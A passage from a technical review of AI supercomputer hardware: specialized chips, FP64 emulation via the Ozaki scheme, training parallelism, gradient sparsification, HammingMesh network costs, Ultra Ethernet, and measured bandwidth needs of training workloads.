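Adding a little specialized hardware to a chip that has none (x = 0) reduces the first term at a rate of (1 − S)(R − 1) and increases the second at a rate of S. It therefore saves time only if S is below 1 − 1/R, which is 90% for units 10 times as efficient. With such units, if half the work is scalable, the best chip gives them 17% of its area and takes 20% less time than a chip without them. If 95% of the work is scalable, specialized units must be more than 20 times as efficient to save any time.

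The result depends on the assumption that specialized units cannot do the scalable work. In a transformer, most of that work is matrix multiplication, which tensor cores speed up. Lu avoids this problem by counting hardware for dense matrices, such as Google's TPU, as programmable, since it can run models that did not exist when it was designed. The argument therefore applies to chips built around one model or one technique, and it does not undermine most of Hoefler's examples. Lu also calls the model behind the argument conceptual, not a method for designing chips, and offers no measurements.

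### What AI chips cost science

Specialization for AI takes resources away from other users. Scientific simulations mostly use FP64, which is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. AI doesn't need that much precision. The peak rates that Uchino and colleagues list, given here in trillions of operations per second, show where chip makers have cut.

| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
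| FP8 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| INT8 | 4,500 | 150 | 250 |
| FP64 | 37 | 1.2 | 33 |

The B300 does FP64 arithmetic at about a thirtieth of the B200's rate, which is unusually slow even for an AI chip. The INT8 rate fell by the same factor, so AI software written for one small number format can also run slower on the B300.

Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, recover FP64 precision by computing a matrix product from many low-precision ones. They build on Ozaki scheme II, which first scales each row of one matrix and each column of the other and converts the entries to integers of up to 53 bits. The products of these integers are far too large for low-precision units, so the method works with remainders.

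The divisors 7, 8 and 9 are enough to multiply 17 by 23 this way. The remainders of 17 are 3, 1 and 8, and those of 23 are 2, 7 and 5. Multiplying them in pairs and taking remainders again gives 6, 7 and 4. The only number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 with these remainders is 391, the correct product. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is only one such number as long as no two divisors share a factor. For matrices, each divisor needs its own low-precision matrix product, and the last step scales the exact result back and rounds it once.

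The number of products needed depends on the format. For rows of 16,384 numbers, the divisors multiplied together must exceed 2¹²¹. An INT8 number has 256 possible values, so each product contributes at most 8 bits, and 16 products are enough. FP8 represents only short runs of consecutive integers exactly, so larger remainders must be split in two, which takes three products instead of one. Mazumder and colleagues searched for the mix of divisors that needs the fewest products and found one that needs 30, down from the previous best of 42. For FP4 they need 59. Hoshino and colleagues needed 75 in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026), though a follow-up from the same team also reached 59.

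On the B300, the FP4 version ran up to 83 times as fast as native FP64, mostly because native FP64 is slow on that chip. Going by peak rates, the same emulated product would be only about 2.7 times as fast as a native one on a B200. Nvidia's own emulation was faster than the group's FP8 version at the largest size on the B300.

### Objections to emulated FP64

The first objection is that entries much smaller than the largest in their row lose digits, because the scaling step keeps 53 bits of that largest entry. Mazumder and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a true emulation for every input. An exact FP4 version needs 78 products if the entries of a row span a factor of 2¹⁶, and 134 if they span a factor of 2⁶⁴. The method also relies on the chip adding integers without rounding, which Nvidia does not document for the B200 and B300.

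In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the loss with another team's implementation. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before, but the emulated result became less accurate as the powers grew. Emulation did, however, give identical results on three different GPUs, unlike native FP64.

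Emulation also needs more memory than native FP64. Two matrices of 40,960 by 40,960 numbers and their product take up 37.5 GB, but emulation with 16 INT8 products raised this to about 120 GB, and a B200 ran out of memory. On that chip, emulation was slower than native FP64 for matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 and smaller, and at most 3.7 times as fast for large ones.

The method's most serious limitation is that it only multiplies matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined 11 scientific programs and benchmarks and found that 10 of them do not depend mainly on FP64 matrix multiplication. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of HPC work. This is a rough figure from an interested party, because all six authors chose the programs and work for AMD, which plans to sell a chip with fast native FP64 in 2027. But a separate test of a physics solver also found that emulation helped little.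 In *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), Nvidia's emulation multiplied large square matrices 3 times as fast on a GB200 but saved at most 8.4% of the solver's time.

The AMD team's measurements also qualify Hoefler's claim that data movement dominates everything else, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again if a chip maker cuts FP64 far enough. Most of the 131 pieces of code they measured are memory-bound on AMD's current chip, which has fast FP64. About 50 would be limited by arithmetic instead on Rubin, and about 100 on AMD's MI455X, an AI chip with slow FP64.

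Some programs could avoid the problem by using less precision. In *Practical Numerical Profiling*, Hoerold, Ivanov and colleagues present a tool that reruns chosen parts of a program with shorter numbers and shows where the results go wrong. They report that scientific programs written for FP64 can "sometimes" tolerate fewer bits. Those that do can use the fast formats directly, without computing 16 to 59 products in place of one.

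## Co-designing the network of an AI supercomputer

Hoefler expects compression to move the bottleneck from the chips to the network that links them. In his June 2025 slides, he writes that more efficient processing makes data movement more important, "especially in the network". This is another case of Amdahl's law. Suppose a training step consists of 80 milliseconds of computation and 20 milliseconds of waiting for the network. If compression makes the computation 10 times as fast but leaves the messages unchanged, the step takes 28 milliseconds, and the network's share rises from 20% to 71%.

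The argument fails if the messages shrink as much as the computation does. Storing numbers in fewer bits can shrink both, but leaving out weights does not shrink the outputs that one layer passes to the next. Those outputs are a large part of the traffic when engineers split a model across many chips.

### Three ways to split training

Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues (2022), in *HammingMesh*, describe three ways to spread training over many accelerators. Engineers can combine them.

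| Split | What one accelerator holds | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| By data | A copy of the model and its own share of the examples | Its gradients, once per training step, for summing with those of the other copies |
| By pipeline stage | One or more consecutive layers | Its layers' outputs to the next stage, and the errors back to the previous one |
| By operator | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results, several times within each layer |

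Hoefler says the operator split requires the most communication. In GPT-3, each layer's output for one training example takes up about 100 MB at four bytes per number. A pipeline passes this amount between layers once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Accelerators that share a layer have to sum 100 MB of partial results four times for the same example, twice in each pass.

If engineers use all three splits, each accelerator has three coordinates: its copy of the model, its pipeline stage and its slice. It exchanges data only with accelerators that differ from it in only one coordinate, and mostly with its direct neighbors. The combined traffic resembles a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which every line closes into a ring.

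Conventional supercomputer networks provide far more bandwidth than this. In a nonblocking fat tree, levels of switches let any half of the accelerators send to the other half at full speed. With 16,384 accelerators at 400 Gbit/s each, one half can send 410 TB/s to the other. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that a 32 by 32 by 16 torus pattern needs at most 51.2 TB/s, so seven-eighths of that bandwidth would go unused.

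The ring also determines how long it takes to sum gradients, an operation called allreduce. Each of p accelerators cuts its gradients into p segments. In every round it passes one segment to its neighbor, which adds its own values for that segment. After p − 1 rounds each accelerator holds the finished sum of one segment, and another p − 1 rounds distribute the sums. In total, each accelerator sends 2(p − 1)/p times the size of its gradients, or just under twice their size in a large ring.

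A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of 16-bit gradients, so each participant sends nearly 280 GB. This takes about 5.6 seconds at 400 Gbit/s (50 GB/s) and 1.4 seconds at 1.6 Tbit/s. Accelerators can overlap some of this time with computation by sending the gradients of some layers while they compute those of others. Splitting each copy of the model across 64 accelerators also leaves each with only 2.2 GB of gradients to sum, which takes about 0.09 seconds at 400 Gbit/s.

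A pipeline leaves accelerators idle while it fills and drains. Chimera, a method by Shigang Li and Hoefler, runs two pipelines in opposite directions so that each fills the other's idle time. According to Hoefler's slides, it trained GPT-2 on 512 to 2,048 GPU nodes 1.38 to 2.34 times as fast as earlier methods that keep all copies of the model synchronized.

### Sending fewer gradients

Hoefler also states in his slides that training with top-k sparsification can skip 90 to 99.9% of gradient values "at similar accuracy". Each accelerator adds its new gradients to those it held back earlier. It sends only the k largest values and keeps the rest, so small values accumulate until they are large enough to send.

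In *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (2018), Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues proved that these methods converge under certain conditions. They tested them on two regression problems and on ResNet-110, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning* (2019) reports a separate test with 16 workers, which gave results very similar to ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet collection. Both papers predate GPT-3, so they are weak evidence for today's language models.

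The top of Hoefler's range is also optimistic. Alistarh and colleagues saw training converge noticeably more slowly when accelerators sent only 0.1 to 1% of the values, so extra training steps offset some of the saved traffic. For neural networks, their proof requires sending more than half of the values because it covers the worst case, in which all values are about equally large. They argue that real gradients are more favorable because a few values account for most of the magnitude.

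Their proof also assumes that the values the accelerators send rarely cancel out. Suppose one accelerator has the gradients (−1001, 500), another has (1001, 500), and each sends only the value with the largest magnitude. The true sum is (0, 1000), but the two sent values add to zero, so the model learns nothing in that step. The assumption held in all three of their tests.

The ring adds a further limit because different accelerators pick different values, so the partial sums gain nonzero entries as they travel around it. If 64 accelerators each sent a random 1% of their values, about 47% of the entries in the final sum would be nonzero. Real choices overlap more than random ones, and Hoefler's group has developed algorithms that limit how much the sums grow.

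### HammingMesh

In his 2023 slides *Towards smart(er) High-Performance Networking Driving Future Simulations*, Hoefler calls conventional supercomputer networks "unaffordable for AI bandwidths". His group designed an alternative, HammingMesh, with engineers at Microsoft, where he developed much of the idea during a sabbatical.

The design puts accelerators on boards, for example in a grid of 4 by 4, and connects neighbors with short, cheap metal traces. Links at the edges of each board lead to switches that connect all boards in the same row or column. The accelerators forward data for one another, so those in the middle of a board need no cable to a switch.

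The design sacrifices bandwidth between arbitrary machines, because all traffic leaving a board has to pass through its edges. If every accelerator in one half of the system sends to the other half, each gets 1/(2a) of its full bandwidth on boards of a by a accelerators, which is an eighth for 4-by-4 boards. Hoefler and colleagues simulated the network packet by packet, without building it, and compared it with other designs for about 16,000 accelerators. In the table, all-to-all means that every accelerator sends to every other.

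| Network | Cost | Allreduce bandwidth (share of optimum) | All-to-all bandwidth (share of full speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonblocking fat tree | $680 million | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Fat tree with 75% less capacity at the top | $271 million | 99.8% | 24.0% |
| HammingMesh, 2-by-2 boards | $224 million | 92.3% | 25.0% |
| HammingMesh, 4-by-4 boards | $43.3 million | 92.2% | 10.5% |
| Two-dimensional torus | $39.5 million | 91.4% | 1.1% |

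The torus is slightly cheaper because it has no switches, but a job on it needs a block of adjacent machines. On HammingMesh, a job can use boards that are far apart, as long as they occupy the same columns in every row. Operators can therefore work around failed boards. With job sizes from an Alibaba cluster, a simple allocation program filled 90% of the simulated system.

The $680 million is based on list prices from spring 2022. With one link per accelerator, a fat tree for 16,384 accelerators needs 1,280 switches at $14,280 each, 16,384 copper cables at $272 and 32,768 optical cables at $603. This adds up to $42.5 million, which the group multiplied by 16 because each accelerator has 16 links. The prices are for 100 Gbit/s equipment, so 16 links give the 1.6 Tbit/s that Hoefler quotes next to the price. The HammingMesh design assumes 400 Gbit/s per link, or 6.4 Tbit/s per accelerator,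 and that relative prices stay the same.

The "10-15x cheaper" bandwidth in Hoefler's slides matches the allreduce results for 4-by-4 boards. Per unit of allreduce bandwidth, they cost 9.3 times less than a nonblocking fat tree for about 1,000 accelerators and 14.5 times less for 16,000. For all-to-all traffic, they have no cost advantage at the smaller size and a 1.7-fold advantage at the larger. The 14.5-fold saving falls to 5.8-fold against the reduced fat tree, which handles allreduce as well as the nonblocking one. The group also excludes the board traces and forwarding circuits from the network's cost because it counts them as part of the accelerators.

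### What a cheaper network saves

*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the network accounts for roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models. At that share, a network that is 10 times cheaper would cut the total cost by 18% (90% of 20%), and a free network would cut it by only 20%.

A slower network can cancel this saving because the expensive accelerators are idle for longer. In the HammingMesh simulations, a GPT-3 training step took 34.8 milliseconds on the nonblocking fat tree and 49.9 on 4-by-4 boards, or 1.43 times as long. Multiplying this by the relative cost of 0.82 gives 1.18, so each step would cost 18% more on the cheaper network. For a mixture-of-experts version of GPT-3, the step took 1.21 times as long, so the two networks would cost about the same per step. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the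 step took 110.1 milliseconds instead of 109.7, so HammingMesh would keep almost all of the 18% saving.

These totals depend on the 20% share and on computation times from A100 GPUs with 32-bit numbers. Hoefler and colleagues report larger savings for all these models because they compare only network costs.

### Ultra Ethernet and its rivals

HammingMesh needs accelerators that can forward each other's traffic. Ultra Ethernet, the standard whose transport working group Hoefler co-chairs, can be deployed more directly because it is meant to run over existing Ethernet networks. In his September 2025 slides, Hoefler says it allows cheap, fast hardware and leaves vendors room to innovate.

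AI clusters already use Ethernet for remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine writes into the memory of another without involving the other's processor. In 2023, Hoefler listed the faults of the current method, which avoids losing packets by having a switch signal its neighbors to pause sending when its buffer fills up. The buffer must have room for everything that arrives before the pause takes effect, which is about 1 MB for an 800 Gbit/s port on a link one kilometer long. Pauses can also spread from switch to switch and hold up unrelated traffic.

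Another fault is that packets must arrive in order. If one is missing, the sender resends it and everything after it. Hoefler puts the wasted bandwidth at less than 0.001% in practice, so the resending hardly matters. The larger problem is that a sender can't spread a message over several paths, because packets on different paths can arrive out of order and the receiver can't tell a late packet from a lost one.

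Ultra Ethernet replaces the part of the system that handles this, the transport protocol. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), written by the specification's authors, calls it the standard's standout contribution and says that chips could run it entirely in hardware. It works in three ways:

- With packet spraying, the sender distributes the packets of one message over many paths, so that no single link fills up while others are idle.
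- The receiver accepts packets out of order and writes each one to its place in memory, and the sender repeats only those that are missing.
- Congestion control slows senders down when queues build up. Spraying cannot prevent this if many machines send to the same receiver at once.

Earlier measurements collected by Bonato and colleagues show how much room there is for improvement. On Oracle's cloud, which used the current Ethernet method, bandwidth fell from 98 Gbit/s to as little as 2.2 Gbit/s. On the Leonardo supercomputer, which uses InfiniBand, the main established alternative to Ethernet, it fell from 395 to 210 Gbit/s. Bandwidth did not fall on Alps, whose Slingshot network is a modified Ethernet. The systems carried different loads, so the differences may not be due to the network technology alone.

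The consortium published version 1.0 in June 2025. In *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*, Kerner (2026) reports that version 1.1 followed in October 2026 and added programmable congestion control and support for scale-up networks, which connect the accelerators within a server or rack. Hoefler counted 90 member companies in September 2025, but this does not measure how many clusters run the standard.

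Ethernet in general is gaining ground. In October 2026, Arista announced designs for Ethernet-based AI networks and partnerships with AMD, Meta, Microsoft and others (Cooney, 2026, *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*). In December, the chip company Marvell canceled its switches for UALink, an open rival to Nvidia's NVLink, and turned to Ethernet-based products (Shilov, 2026, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*). Both reports support Hoefler's bet on Ethernet more than Ultra Ethernet itself, since vendors can sell Ethernet equipment that does not follow the new standard.

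InfiniBand and NVLink still have advantages. In July, Morgan (2026) wrote in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* that many HPC laboratories may still prefer InfiniBand for linking servers. NVLink offers far more bandwidth over short distances. The HammingMesh paper lists 7.2 Tbit/s for Nvidia's H100, 18 times the rate of the fastest InfiniBand adapters at the time. In the Azure cluster that Bonato and colleagues studied, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a rack, so the heavy traffic from splitting operators across GPUs can stay within the rack.

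### How much bandwidth AI jobs need

Hoefler's case for cheap bandwidth assumes that AI jobs can use it. Bonato and colleagues tested this in the study they presented at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026. Microsoft Azure partly funded the work.

They recorded training and inference runs, including every message and what had to happen before it. They then calculated how long each run would take on a faster or slower network. In their model, a message of m bytes takes at least L + m × G to arrive, plus a small fixed overhead, where L is the network's latency and G is the time per byte. A solver finds the shortest total time that satisfies all these conditions.

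One training step can involve billions of operations, too many to solve together, but the same communication patterns recur. A training step of Llama 8B contained 202 group operations such as allreduce, of only 15 distinct kinds. Solving each kind once cut the calculation from 83 minutes to less than two and changed the result by 0.7%. For xAI's Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, the predicted time for 4,096 GPUs was within 10% of the measured time.

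The results differed sharply between workloads:

| Workload | GPUs | Effect of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, training | 128 | Large up to 800 Gbit/s, small above |
| Grok-1, training | 4,096 | Almost none |
| Llama 8B, inference | 8 | Little |

For Llama 70B, raising the bandwidth from 100 to 200 Gbit/s roughly halved the time per step. Raising it from 800 to 1,600 Gbit/s nearly doubled the cost of the network and saved only a small fraction of the time. The group also reports that a step takes nearly 30 times as long at 20 Gbit/s. This can't be relative to the stated baseline of 200 Gbit/s, because cutting the bandwidth to a tenth can make a program take at most 10 times as long.

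Latencies of 1 to 50 microseconds, which are typical of supercomputers, hardly affected either training run. Longer latencies, such as those between distant data centers, would matter. With a latency of one millisecond, a Grok step on 4,096 GPUs would take about 31 seconds instead of 11. Occasional delays had little effect, lengthening the step by at most 1% when 1% of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5.

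These findings weaken the case for very fast networks. Hoefler's $680 million example assumes 1.6 Tbit/s per accelerator, but Llama 70B gained little above half that rate. A cheaper network would still save money for Grok, but so would a slower one. For some workloads, then, his claim that data movement dominates everything else does not hold for the outer network. The study varied only the links between servers, so it does not show how much time the GPUs spend moving data inside the chip or over NVLink.

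The group's estimates are lower bounds that leave out congestion, so real systems may need more bandwidth. Grok ran on newer GPUs with an 800 Gbit/s network, while Llama ran on Alps with 200 Gbit/s, so the model alone may not explain the contrast. The group also kept computation speed fixed and warns that faster chips could expose more of the communication. Hoefler predicts the same effect from compression, but the study did not test it.
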